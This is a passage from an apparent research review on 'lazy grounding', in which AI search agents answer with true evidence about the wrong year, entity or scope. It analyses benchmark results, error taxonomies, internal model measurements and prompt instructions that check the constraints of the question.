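False evidence can still mislead a model that also has the correct evidence. Besides the 21.0% in MisleadQA, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer to 8 of the 100 DRNoise tasks even when its prompt contained every record. The search agents that Yang, Zeng and Li tested also repeated false claims in some runs where they had found the correct passage.

The matching figure for true off-target evidence in MisleadQA is 0.9%. This suggests that such evidence does most of its harm when the gold evidence is missing and the agent has to choose between a nearby answer and none. If so, lazy grounding is largely a problem of incomplete searches.

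Two earlier results suggest that 0.9% is too optimistic for real documents. Amiraz and colleagues found that distracting passages, many of them real Wikipedia extracts, lowered accuracy even when the model also had a passage with the answer. In TruthTrap, Llama 3.1 8B got more than 40% of the English questions wrong even when an explanation of the right answer accompanied the misleading hint. In MisleadQA, the same model chose the nearby answer in only 0.1% of cases when it had the correct text. TruthTrap included questions that the model could not answer on its own, which explains part of the difference. But MisleadQA's correct text also states the answer and its scope explicitly in one sentence, which few web pages do.

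Zhang and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with such a low rate. Their agents adopted the nearby answer in 6.2% to 33.7% of runs on questions they had answered correctly in the clean runs. The agents must have been able to find the gold evidence for most of those questions, unless they had answered from memory or by luck.

One explanation is that the agents missed the gold evidence in the augmented runs, either because the planted records pushed it out of the results or because the agents stopped searching once they had an answer. MisleadQA's rates give a rough idea of how often this would have to happen. Suppose that an agent adopts the nearby answer in 0.9% of runs in which it sees gold evidence and in 29.3% of runs in which it doesn't. To reach the average of 16.8%, it would have to miss the gold evidence in about 56% of runs:

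0.56 × 29.3% + 0.44 × 0.9% ≈ 16.8%

That is a lot of missed evidence, but Yang, Zeng and Li's agents missed the correct passage even more often when the collection held eight copies of a false claim. Those agents saw only three passages per search, while Zhang and colleagues' agents saw ten results. The borrowed rates also can't be exactly right for search agents. Under those rates, GPT-5 mini's adoption rate on BrowseComp-Plus could be at most 29.3%, even if it missed the gold evidence every time, but its actual rate was 33.7%.

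The other explanation is that agents sometimes see the gold evidence and give the nearby answer anyway. Tongyi DeepResearch did some form of this at least once, when it worked out that a set of clues described Casey Means and then answered with her brother's name, but a single case cannot show how common this is.

The main results of *Lazy Grounding* do not give separate adoption rates for runs in which the agent had seen gold evidence and runs in which it had not. The existing logs may be enough to calculate them. BrowseComp-Plus would be the easiest to start with, because its collection is fixed and researchers can identify in advance which documents support each gold answer. They could then check whether any of those documents appeared in the agent's results before it answered, and whether the agent had opened them or seen only a snippet. If adoption fell close to zero in the runs with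 gold evidence, better search and more persistence would remove most of the problem. If it stayed near 17%, agents would still make the mistake with a perfect search engine.

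## Why agents carry over the wrong answer

An agent that finds the University of Hong Kong's 2023 staff count, 108, and gives it for 2024 may have overlooked the year on the page. It may also have read the year and used the number anyway, or stopped searching before it reached the 2024 count. The answer is the same in every case, so researchers can't tell from it which of these happened. They have looked for other evidence by asking models about the mismatch directly, reading search logs and measuring activity inside the models.

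### Overlooking the mismatch

Wang and colleagues tested whether their six models could recognize that a text was about the wrong entity, time or place. They sampled 200 MisleadQA questions and showed each model a question with one text at a time. The model had to say whether the text applied to the question, regardless of whether its claim was true, or answer that it could not tell.

The models judged the correct text applicable every time. They judged the false text applicable in 96.0% of cases, which is also right, because a false claim about the right year still concerns that year. But they judged the true off-target text not applicable in only 62.4% of cases, even though each text stated its scope.

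The gap arises partly because models tend to reply "applicable". A model that always gave this reply would score 100% on the correct and false texts and 0% on the off-target ones.

Wang and colleagues then compared these judgments with the same models' answers in the main experiment. The last two columns below cover only questions the model had answered correctly without any text.

| Model | Off-target texts judged not applicable (of 200) | Nearby answers where judged not applicable | Nearby answers where judged applicable |
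|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 194 | 13 of 99 | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 179 | 10 of 91 | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 4 of 58 | 12 of 22 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 108 | 38 of 61 | 30 of 32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 91 | 5 of 50 | 16 of 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 6 of 32 | 10 of 30 |

On average, the models gave the nearby answer 66.1% of the time when they had judged the off-target text applicable and 20.3% when they had judged it not applicable. The first average is unreliable because each model has equal weight, so Gemma's single question makes up a sixth of it. Pooling the questions across models gives 52% and 19%. The difference is still large, as one would expect if overlooking the mismatch caused many of the errors.

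### Noticing the mismatch and answering anyway

Recognizing the mismatch did not reliably prevent the error. Of the 154 nearby answers in this sample, 76 were on questions where the model had correctly judged that the text did not apply. OLMo 2 gave half of those 76, but the share is similar without it (38 of 85).

If the models had recognized every mismatch and their error rate had fallen to the rate for the mismatches they did recognize, the average rate of nearby answers would have dropped from 27.7% to 20.3%, or from 18.5% to 12.0% without OLMo 2. This rough estimate assumes that the questions with recognized and unrecognized mismatches are otherwise alike, which they may not be.

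Recognition also does not explain some of the differences between models. OLMo 2 and Qwen3 8B recognized about the same number of mismatches, but OLMo 2 gave the nearby answer on 69 of 94 questions and Qwen3 8B on 16 of 80.

However, these figures don't prove that the models noticed the mismatch while they were answering. Wang and colleagues asked for the judgment and the answer in separate requests, and only the request for a judgment drew attention to scope. A model could recognize a mismatch when asked about it but miss it when choosing an answer. The 20.3% probably includes both cases in which the model noticed the mismatch but answered anyway and cases in which it never made the comparison.

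A search agent's log is more informative on this point because it records both the reasoning and the answer from a single run. In the Casey Means case that Zhang and colleagues describe, Tongyi DeepResearch worked out the right name but then answered with her brother's. But a log is still incomplete evidence, because a model's written reasoning may leave out things that affected its answer.

### Stopping the search too soon

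Agents can also go wrong because they stop searching once they find something that resembles an answer. The clearest evidence comes from *DRNOISE*, which adds one false page to a collection with truthful records scattered across it. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task without the false page and 4.5 with it. It retrieved enough records to establish the right answer on 45 of 100 tasks without the false page, but on only 16 with it.

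In all 68 tasks where the agent switched from the right answer to the false one, it retrieved at least one truthful record as well as the false page. It retrieved a complete set of truthful records in only 10 of those tasks.

An agent can sometimes answer without a complete set, though. GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks in the run without the false page, so it must have solved at least 36 of them without a complete set, perhaps by combining records from the two sets available for each task. Some of the other 58 switched tasks may therefore have had enough evidence.

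The paper separates failing to find a refutation from failing to use one. Consider an agent that has found the false page but nothing yet that contradicts it. The probability that it ends with the false answer is

d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

Here *r* is the probability that the agent obtains a refutation before it stops. δ₀ is the probability that it gives the false answer if it stops without a refutation, and δ₁ is the probability that it gives the false answer even though it has one.

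Take some invented numbers. If the agent obtains a refutation 40% of the time, gives the false answer 90% of the time without one and 20% of the time with one, then

d = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

Searching longer might raise *r* to 0.8, which would lower *d* to 0.34. But an agent that always found the refutation would still give the false answer 20% of the time, and only better use of the evidence would lower that rate.

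The paper also relates *r* to the agent's habits. Suppose that an agent needs *m* steps of progress to reach a refutation, that it stops with probability *s* before each search, and that each search makes one step of progress with probability *p*. With an unlimited search budget,

r = ((1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p))^m

In the earlier example, with *s* at 0.2 and *m* at 5, the agent has a 33% chance of reaching the refutation if every search makes progress. If only half of its searches make progress, the chance falls to 13%. Besides wasting time, each poor query gives the agent another opportunity to stop.

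DRNoise does not estimate these quantities for real agents, but its counts suggest that δ₁ can be high. A complete set of records identifies the right answer and so refutes the false one. GPT-5.4 retrieved a complete set in 16 runs with the false page, and at least 10 of those runs ended in the false answer. The sample is tiny, and we know only that the search tool returned the records, not whether the agent understood them. Still, stopping too soon is a poor explanation for these 10 errors.

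It is also much higher than GPT-5.4's 8% rate when the prompt contained all the records from the start. Records that arrive over several searches, mixed with other documents, may be harder to combine than records supplied together.

The researchers read three failed runs closely, which they chose to illustrate different situations:

- In a task about a code name, the agent stopped after two searches, when its records still allowed both the right answer and the false one. Without the false page it had made four searches and answered correctly.
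- In a task about company branches, the question required a battery that was online in June. The agent retrieved a record showing that the false branch's battery was under maintenance, but named that branch anyway.
- In a supplier task, the agent had enough records by its seventh search to identify the right company. They also showed that the false one had delivered a shipment 36 minutes late. The agent retrieved the record of the late delivery again on its ninth search and still chose that company.

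The agent made more searches in the supplier run than in the matching run without the false page, where it made five. The extra searches did not help because the agent already had the information it needed.

The comparison with lazy grounding fails because of how DRNoise defines a refutation. A record refutes the false page only if the two conflict about the same entity, period and conditions. By that definition, only evidence about 2024 could refute 108. The University of Hong Kong's page is about the wrong year, which doesn't refute the figure because the university could have appointed 108 people in both years.

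The equation still applies to lazy grounding if *r* is defined as the probability of finding such evidence. δ₀ then covers every run that ends without it, including runs where the agent noticed the wrong year. The previous section's estimate that agents would have to miss the gold evidence in about 56% of runs comes from this equation, with MisleadQA's rates for δ₀ and δ₁.

Nearby evidence may also shorten searches, as DRNoise's false page did. Copies of a claim made Search-R1 search less, whether the claim was true or false.

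### What happens inside the network

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every word or part of a word, and the model uses these lists to produce its answer. Yeh and Li compared the lists at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, when the prompt contained a relevant, distracting or random document. They tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next 80B on questions from four datasets.

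In Llama 4, the lists for prompts with random documents had formed a separate group by layer 23. The lists for relevant and distracting documents stayed mixed together until about layer 35 and still overlapped at the last layer. The network seems to distinguish documents on the wrong subject early, but has more trouble distinguishing documents that support the answer from those that are on the right subject but don't support it.

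This indirectly supports the view that models often overlook a mismatch of scope, since the 2023 staff page would count as a distracting document. But Yeh and Li examined only one position in the text, so the model could have represented the difference elsewhere. They also counted any closely related passage that didn't support the answer as distracting, and many of those passages may not have offered a competing answer.

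When a prompt contained one relevant document and three distracting ones, the lists stayed close to those for the relevant document alone. This agrees with the MisleadQA results, where models rarely gave the nearby answer if they also had the correct text. But accuracy sometimes fell more than the internal measurements might suggest. On PopQA questions that Qwen3-Next could not answer from memory, adding the three distracting documents lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 57.1%.

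*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a prompt contains text that doesn't help answer the question. It uses the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" as an example. Before choosing the next word, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The table shows how much the score for "Berlin" changed when the prompt began with another sentence or word.

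| Text placed first | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The sentence about France is nearby evidence because it is true and answers the same question about another country. Yet it raised the score for the right answer, "Berlin", by 1.8, which multiplies the odds of "Berlin" by about six against any word whose score stays the same. The sentence probably works as an example, showing the model that a country's name should lead to its capital.

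But the table does not give the score for "Paris", which may have risen even more. So the example shows that a related fact can strengthen the right answer, but not whether it makes the wrong one less likely. The model also already knew Germany's capital well, whereas it probably has no memory of how many academics joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024. If so, an example of the right form would have little to strengthen.

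The main results concern unrelated text, such as the sentences about computers. Kukreja and colleagues traced its effects through the attention heads of five fairly small models. These components carry information from earlier words to the point where the model writes the next one. When the prompt contained only the question, certain heads drew on the question's words. Adding unrelated text shifted some of their attention to it.

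These heads then made words from the unrelated text more likely, but this had almost no direct effect on the score for the right answer. That score fell mainly because the heads carried less information from the question. The network still contained the information about Germany, but it contributed less to the prediction.

To test whether these heads mattered, the researchers stopped about ten of them in each model from attending to the added text. Across four tasks, this restored an average of 57% of the accuracy lost when the text was added. The recovery was smallest, at 48.5%, on a task where the added text was Wikipedia paragraphs that did not support the answer.

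A similar process could explain why a model that recognizes a mismatch when asked about it still gives the wrong answer. The heads might carry 108 forward from the 2023 page while carrying less of "2024" from the question. This is conjecture, because the main analysis used unrelated text that offered no competing answer. Kukreja and colleagues also found that largely different heads retrieve answers from helpful text. Nearby evidence closely resembles helpful text, so those retrieval heads might be the ones that pick out 108.

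### Differences between models

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of runs in which Tongyi DeepResearch gave the nearby answer and Gemini 3 Flash gave the right one. They found that Gemini was more selective about ready answers and also more often kept the exact constraint in the question.

The two published pairs mainly illustrate this tendency to keep the constraint. Gemini kept the year in the Hong Kong question, and in the Means question it stayed with the person described instead of switching to her brother.

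Being selective about evidence overlaps with keeping track of the constraint, because an agent can reject a snippet for having the wrong year only if it still retains the right one. The search logs could help tell the two failures apart. An agent that had lost the constraint would probably start writing queries without the year, or with the wrong one. An agent that was not selective enough would keep searching for 2024 but then take a number from a 2023 snippet.

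Neither habit looks like a fixed trait of a model, since Gemini lost the constraint in the fungi case and Tongyi DeepResearch kept the one in the Mercedes Sosa case. The researchers chose the pairs by their outcomes, so a fairer comparison would also include the runs in which Gemini gave the nearby answer and Tongyi DeepResearch did not.

Zhang and colleagues mention training as one possible source of the difference, along with tool use and the way a model keeps track of its context. Their experiment can't distinguish between these, since the three agents come from different companies and differ in many ways.

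Yeh and Li compared versions of the same model before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. They gave both versions of Gemma 3 27B questions from the TriviaQA dataset, each with a distracting document. On questions the model could answer without documents, wrong answers rose from 15.8% before this training to 29.7% after it, and abstentions rose from 4.7% to 61.8%. On questions it could not answer without documents, wrong answers fell from 72.4% to 25.1%.

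Training can evidently have a large effect on how a model responds to distracting text, but the direction varies. These figures, however, count every wrong answer, including those that did not come from the document, and instruction tuning changes too many things at once to show which one mattered. No published experiment isolates a cause of lazy grounding in training. Researchers could try to do so by training two copies of the same model on the same search tasks, rewarding only one of them for abstaining when it finds only nearby evidence, and comparing how often each gives the nearby answer.

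## What grounding does and does not guarantee

When an agent gives the University of Hong Kong's 2023 staff count for 2024, it makes the kind of error that developers hoped retrieval would prevent, and it can cite a genuine page for it. The case for retrieval as a defence against hallucination amounts to a short argument:

1. The answer comes from a retrieved document.
2. The document is true.
3. Therefore, the answer is correct.

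In the Hong Kong case, both premises are true but the conclusion is false. The argument is missing the premise that the document applies to the question.

In the notation used earlier, a true document establishes v(s′), but the question is about v(s). The document answers the question only when its scope s′ covers the question's scope s.

| Premise | Typical check | Result for the 2023 page |
|---|---|---|
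| The answer comes from a retrieved document | Look for the answer in the cited page | Passes, because the page contains 108 |
| The document is true | Judge the source, verify the claim or compare it with other documents | Passes, because the count is right for 2023 |
| The document applies to the question | Compare the page's entity, time, place and attribute with the question's | Fails, because the years differ |

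Most of the poisoning defences described earlier test the second premise. Zhang and colleagues also mention research on making models robust to misleading context. A model trained this way might reject the 2023 page, but probably only if its training included true pages as well as false ones.

A search engine can judge a site's reliability before anyone asks a question, but not whether a document will apply to that question. It can't mark the 2023 page as unsuitable, because that page is right for someone who asks about 2023.

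### A stricter meaning of "grounded"

A defender of grounding could reply that 108 was never a grounded answer. Rashkin and colleagues proposed a strict standard, "attributable to identified sources", under which the source must support the claim itself. One way to apply such a standard is to put "according to this page" in front of the claim. "According to this page, 108 academics joined in 2024" is false, because the page gives that number for 2023. On this view, lazy grounding shows only that agents sometimes fail to ground their answers. Zhang and colleagues nearly agree, because they blame the grounding and not the evidence.

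The reply is right about the strict standard. If "grounded" means that a document supports the full claim, the first premise includes the missing one and the argument is valid. But retrieving and citing documents isn't enough to meet this standard, because someone or something also has to compare each claim with its source. In practice, search agents usually meet only the looser standard described earlier, that a retrieved page contains the answer.

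Short answers make the two standards easy to confuse because they leave out the scope. The agent answered "108", which becomes a claim about 2024 only when combined with the question. A checker given only the answer and the page will find the number but have no year to compare. It can find the mismatch if it is given the full sentence "108 new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024" instead.

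Strict attribution also doesn't ensure that an answer is useful. "The university appointed 108 academics in 2023" is true and fully supported by the page, but it doesn't answer a question about 2024. It is still a much better reply than "108", because the user can see the year. A complete check would cover both whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim answers the question.

Even the looser standard can fail. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists "surface-level skimming" as an error, in which an agent relies on search snippets without opening the pages. If a snippet gives a number without the year, the agent can't tell from the snippet which year the number covers. Agents can also cite the wrong document for a correct answer. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*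 mentions a Peking University benchmark on which leading models often did this when analysing documents.

Despite these problems, citations are still valuable, but only to users who check them. A user who opens the page cited for 108 can discover the mistake in seconds, whereas an answer from the model's memory has no cited page to check.

### How often answers meet the stricter standard

In *GaRAGe*, Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues at Amazon (2025) measured the difference between using any retrieved passage and using only relevant ones. They collected 2,366 questions and about 35,000 passages from the web and from private collections such as company emails. Professional annotators judged whether each passage answered the question, gave related information, was outdated, was irrelevant or was of unknown value. The annotators also wrote a reference answer for each question the passages could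 answer.

Eleven language models then answered the questions from the passages. GPT-4o judged whether each response adequately addressed the question, split it into sentences and checked each sentence against the passages. A response passed only if it was adequate and the passages supported every sentence that needed support. The researchers scored the responses once against all the passages and once against only the relevant ones.

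| Model | Adequate and supported by any passages | Adequate and supported by relevant passages | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 66.6% | 60.7% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.5% | 59.4% | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 61.0% | 52.9% | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.7% | 48.9% | 15.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.4% | 36.9% | 11.5 |

The last column estimates the share of responses that would pass a loose check but fail a strict one. It ranges from 3.3 to 15.8 points across the eleven models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost a quarter of the responses that passed the loose check failed the strict one.

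Not all of these failures are wrong answers. The responses were long, and a single sentence drawn from an irrelevant passage, even harmless background, was enough to fail one. The figures also rely on GPT-4o, one of the models under test. But the standard was achievable. In a separate check of 300 of the human-written answers, 97% of the claims had support in at least one passage.

The results for the 427 questions that the passages could not answer are closer to lazy grounding. The right response to these was to say that the evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o did so most often, but only 31.1% of the time. When the passages were sufficient, none of the eleven models declined to answer more than 3.3% of the time. The models seem to have treated the presence of passages on the subject as a reason to answer.

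Sorodoc and colleagues also found that most of the larger models did worse on questions whose answers change quickly. Nova Pro's strict score was 51.7% on these and 65.3% on questions with fixed answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, scoring about the same on both (46.4% and 46.6%). Outdated passages are a likely reason for the lower scores, although the researchers also expected quickly changing questions to come with noisier search results.

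All the models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The models also received a fixed set of passages and could not search for better ones. None was tested without passages, so GaRAGe can't show whether retrieval made their answers better or worse.

### When searching does worse than not searching

In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with newer models. The team, from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, asked whether search agents discover answers or mainly confirm what they already know. They first had models answer benchmark questions without tools. They then gave the models a search tool for the BrowseComp-Plus collection, but removed every document that supported the correct answer. The remaining documents were either irrelevant or "hard negatives", which look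 relevant but don't support the answer.

The scores below count a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

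Every model did worse with the search tool than without it. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly from memory in at least one of four attempts, so a lack of knowledge alone can't explain its 8.0% score with search.

Search can still help. Ordinary web search raised BrowseComp scores by 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5 and 49.4 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The harm appeared when the search could not succeed, which is also when off-target evidence would be most dangerous.

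Fan and colleagues suggest that the remaining documents led the models away from correct answers. The Decoder similarly says that searching leads agents away from a correct "gut-feeling" answer. But the main results don't separate wrong answers from missing ones. Without tools, the models had to answer from memory and had four chances to guess. With search, an agent might have found no support and declined to answer, or run out of steps. Only runs that ended in a wrong answer taken from a hard negative would resemble lazy grounding.

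What the agent should have done in these runs also depends on the purpose of grounding. Fan and colleagues think a robust agent should keep a plausible answer from memory when its search finds nothing useful. Under the strict standard of attribution, that answer would be ungrounded, and the agent should decline or make clear that it is answering from memory. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore result from behaviour that a cautious developer would want, though a user who wants the best available answer would still see it as a loss.

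### Confirming guesses and accepting documents

Fan and colleagues also examined how agents search when the supporting documents are available. They traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. In more than half of the queries, that information came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a search result. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the agents used that evidence within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time, depending on the model.

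These agents seem too attached to their own ideas, while an agent that grounds lazily seems too ready to accept what it finds. The two findings are compatible if an agent's behaviour depends on whether it already has an answer in mind. It might search for confirmation and ignore other leads when it has a guess, but take the first value of the right kind it finds when it doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues' results give this explanation weak support. Averaged over their twelve pairs of agent and benchmark, the adoption rate was 22.4% on questions the agent had got wrong in the clean run and 16.8% on those it had got right, but three pairs showed the reverse. A correct answer in the clean run is also poor evidence that the agent already knew the answer, because it could have found it by searching. A better test would be to ask the model each question without tools first, then compare adoption between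 the questions it could and could not answer from memory.

The form of the evidence may matter too. A supporting document for a BrowseComp question may settle only one of several clues, whereas Zhang and colleagues' planted records offered a complete answer. An agent might neglect the first kind of document and accept the second because only the first needs further reasoning. *DRNOISE* found that agents similarly preferred one page with a finished answer to truthful records they had to combine.

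An agent can reasonably start its search from a guess. A librarian given a list of clues would also think of candidates and look them up. The agent goes wrong when it counts any page about its candidate as confirmation. This mistake can also be lazy grounding, because the agent accepts a true document without checking that it supports the claim.

Fan and colleagues wrote 335 questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days, to make it harder for models to answer from memory. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop ranged from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 points for ByteDance's Seed 2.0. People solved about the same share of both sets, 31% and 30%, which suggests that the new questions weren't simply harder.

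The question about the Hong Kong staff count is probably one of these recent, obscure ones. Nobody has reported adoption rates for such questions, but such questions would test lazy grounding better than benchmarks that models can partly answer from memory.

### Right answers for bad reasons

An answer can also be correct without being grounded. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, which scores the steps of a search as well as its result. Three experts labelled 190 search logs to develop the scoring scheme. GPT-4.1-mini, whose labels agreed substantially with theirs, then applied it to 28,493 logs from agents built on a small model with 7 billion parameters.

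The reasoning quality index is the share of reasoning steps in a log whose factual content the retrieved evidence supports, averaged over all logs. The highest score, 0.27, went to the base model given only a few examples in its prompt. Four other agents were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Most of them answered more accurately than the prompted model, but all scored lower on the index.

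The index probably makes the agents look worse than they were. It includes steps where the agent plans its next search, which scored below 0.2 for every agent. A plan often has little factual content to support. When the agents summarized what they had found, scores were much higher, reaching 0.63 for Search-R1.

Shao and colleagues also rated the evidence an agent had at each point, calling it good if it was clear and sufficient to answer the question. The agents trained by reinforcement learning were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without supporting evidence.

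The 8.4% shows that some correct answers had no support in the retrieved documents. Memory and luck are the obvious explanations, although the researchers had removed questions that agents could answer without searching. The 31.6% is more worrying for grounding as a defence, because these agents usually answered wrongly even when they had sufficient evidence. They were small models by 2026 standards, and some of their errors may reflect strict scoring or mistakes in GPT-4.1-mini's labels, but sufficient evidence clearly did not guarantee a correct answer.

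Larger models also make errors on the way to correct answers. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 tasks, each with two kinds of agent software, for 2,790 runs. They divided each run's log into short stretches of work, such as a search or a decision. Language models flagged possible errors, and experts reviewed them. The researchers counted a stretch as an error if the agent made or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected how it reached its answer. They did not count failed searches or tentative ideas.

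Such errors appeared in 97.3% of the runs that failed, but also in 36.9% of the runs that succeeded. The published totals imply that about half of all runs succeeded, so roughly 500 runs reached the right answer despite at least one error. In one of these, the agent had to identify an essay from clues about its author's studies and later lectures. It named the correct essay, on the Crimean War, but its chain of evidence did not support the choice.

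Agents rarely made errors while searching but often made them when drawing conclusions. The experts marked 2.9% of retrieval stretches as errors, compared with 60.5% of stretches where the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of those where it wrote its final answer. This fits the view that agents often find usable documents and then misuse them.

The contrast is partly due to how errors are defined, since a failed search doesn't count as an error but choosing a candidate without enough support does. The experts could also see the correct answer while they worked, which may have made them more likely to mark decisions that led elsewhere as errors. These effects probably don't explain all of such a large gap, but the 60.5% should not be read as the chance that any given decision is wrong.

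### Mismatches without an attacker

Nobody planted misleading pages in these runs, so the agents' errors arose from ordinary searching. Some involved information that was true but outside the scope of the question.

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 203 practical research tasks in Chinese and English, such as comparing companies or looking up government policies. The agents wrote full reports, which a language model graded against about 20 requirements per task. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, meeting 63.4% of the requirements by weight.

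Wang, Jin and colleagues call one recurring fault a temporal scope violation. Some tasks asked about the situation up to an earlier date, but agents sometimes used current figures or later events. This information could be accurate on the day of the search and still be wrong for the period in the question. The problem was most noticeable in the model Hy4 Preview.

This is the reverse of the Hong Kong error, with a newer figure used in place of an older one. A search tool that favours recent pages might therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other, because the right date depends on the question.

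The study gives no count of these violations, and its overall scores also reflect missing details and unfinished reports. The study is good evidence that the problem occurs in current agents even when no documents have been planted, but it does not show how common the problem is.

A question about snooker shows how a mismatch can occur partway through a search. The agent had to identify a match from a long list of conditions and report the total points scored. The conditions covered both players' scoring, the referee's career and the year the losing player turned professional, which had to be between 2010 and 2017. The correct total was 1,419.

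According to Wang, Feng and colleagues, the agent settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel, before checking that it met all the conditions. It then found that Zhao had turned professional in 2016 and counted this as satisfying the condition about the loser. The fact was true and had the right form, but it was about the wrong player, because Zhao had won the match.

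This step fits the pattern of lazy grounding because the agent needed to find when the loser turned professional but accepted the date when the winner did. The run as a whole fits the definition less neatly, because the agent's final answer was not the answer to a nearby question. The agent had already chosen the wrong match before it confused the players. It kept looking for facts to support that choice, and accepted one that matched only loosely, even though the scoring and the referee's dates remained unconfirmed.

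Long questions give an agent many chances to make this kind of error. If a question has eight conditions and the agent judges each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will judge all eight correctly only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). The agent may cite a real source for each judgment, so its list of citations would look just as convincing if one of them were about the wrong player.

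Most of the auditing systems that reviewed this log flagged the use of the winner's year, but many missed the earlier decision to pursue the wrong match. The first error was also hard to find in a larger test on 1,000 logs. When four models simply read each log and marked the errors, they correctly identified the first one in only 10% to 16% of cases. A procedure that listed the agent's claims and checked the support for each raised this to between 20% and 24%.

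## Ways to check that evidence fits the question

Finding an error in a finished search log is hard, even for a model with no other task. The agent would do better to compare each document with the question while it searches. The easiest way to encourage this is to add an instruction to its prompt.

### An instruction to keep the constraints fixed

Zhang and colleagues tested one such instruction. They told the agent to keep the original question and its constraints in mind, and to work out exactly what each new piece of evidence supported before using it. The agent could use evidence about a related question to guide further searches, but could not base its answer on that evidence unless it also satisfied the original question.

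They tried this with GPT-5 mini on the 100 XBench questions, with three runs per condition. The augmented runs ended as follows:

| Outcome | Original prompt | Constraint-checking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 52.0% | 53.7% |
| Nearby answer | 20.7% | 14.3% |
| Anything else | 27.3% | 32.0% |

The last row is the remainder, which covers other wrong answers and empty replies.

The adoption rate fell by 6.4 points, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.0, so the true improvement could be very small or almost twice the estimate. The instruction did no visible harm in clean runs, where accuracy was 64.0% with the original prompt and 64.3% with the new one. But it recovered few correct answers, as the planted records still lowered accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 12.0 under the original prompt.

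Most of the avoided adoptions seem to have become other errors. On questions the agent had answered correctly in the clean runs, the adoption rate fell from 19.3% to 11.4%. Per 100 questions, that gives roughly:

- 64.0% × 19.3% ≈ 12.4 adoptions with the original prompt
- 64.3% × 11.4% ≈ 7.3 adoptions with the constraint-checking prompt

If the agent had given the correct answer in those five cases instead, the loss of accuracy should have shrunk by about 5 points, but it shrank by 1.3. This arithmetic is approximate because it uses totals, not individual runs. The instruction may also have made the agent use the records as clues less often, so it solved fewer of the questions it had missed in the clean runs.

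Some of the new failures may be empty replies, which would be an improvement for the user, but the published rates don't show how many.

An instruction can make an agent reject 108 as the number of new academic staff in 2024, but the agent still has to find the correct number, 123. This may be why the instruction helped less on questions the agent had got wrong in the clean runs. Adoption on those questions fell only from 23.1% to 19.6%.

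The test also favoured the instruction, whose last part describes the planted evidence almost exactly. A developer who knows about lazy grounding could write the same sentence, but the result doesn't show that a vaguer request to be careful would work, or how Tongyi DeepResearch, which adopted nearby answers more often on XBench, would respond.

### An instruction to abstain

Wang and colleagues tested a stricter instruction on their multiple-choice questions. Under this instruction, the models had to use only evidence that applied to the exact entity, time, population and conditions in the question, without correcting it from outside knowledge. If the applicable evidence was missing or contradictory, they had to choose "insufficient information".

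The table shows how the six models' average results changed, with the original prompt first and the new instruction second.

| Text in the prompt | Correct | Nearby answer | "Insufficient information" | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True off-target text | 56.8% → 7.0% | 29.3% → 15.1% | 12.2% → 77.9% | 1.7% → 0.1% |
| False text | 17.9% → 13.9% | 75.4% → 69.4% | 6.4% → 13.2% | 0.3% → 3.5% |
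| Correct text | 98.7% → 91.3% | 0.6% → 3.1% | 0.2% → 0.8% | 0.6% → 4.8% |
| Correct and true off-target texts | 98.8% → 93.8% | 0.9% → 1.9% | 0.0% → 2.0% | 0.2% → 2.3% |
| Correct and false texts | 77.1% → 42.3% | 21.0% → 12.6% | 1.7% → 44.5% | 0.2% → 0.7% |

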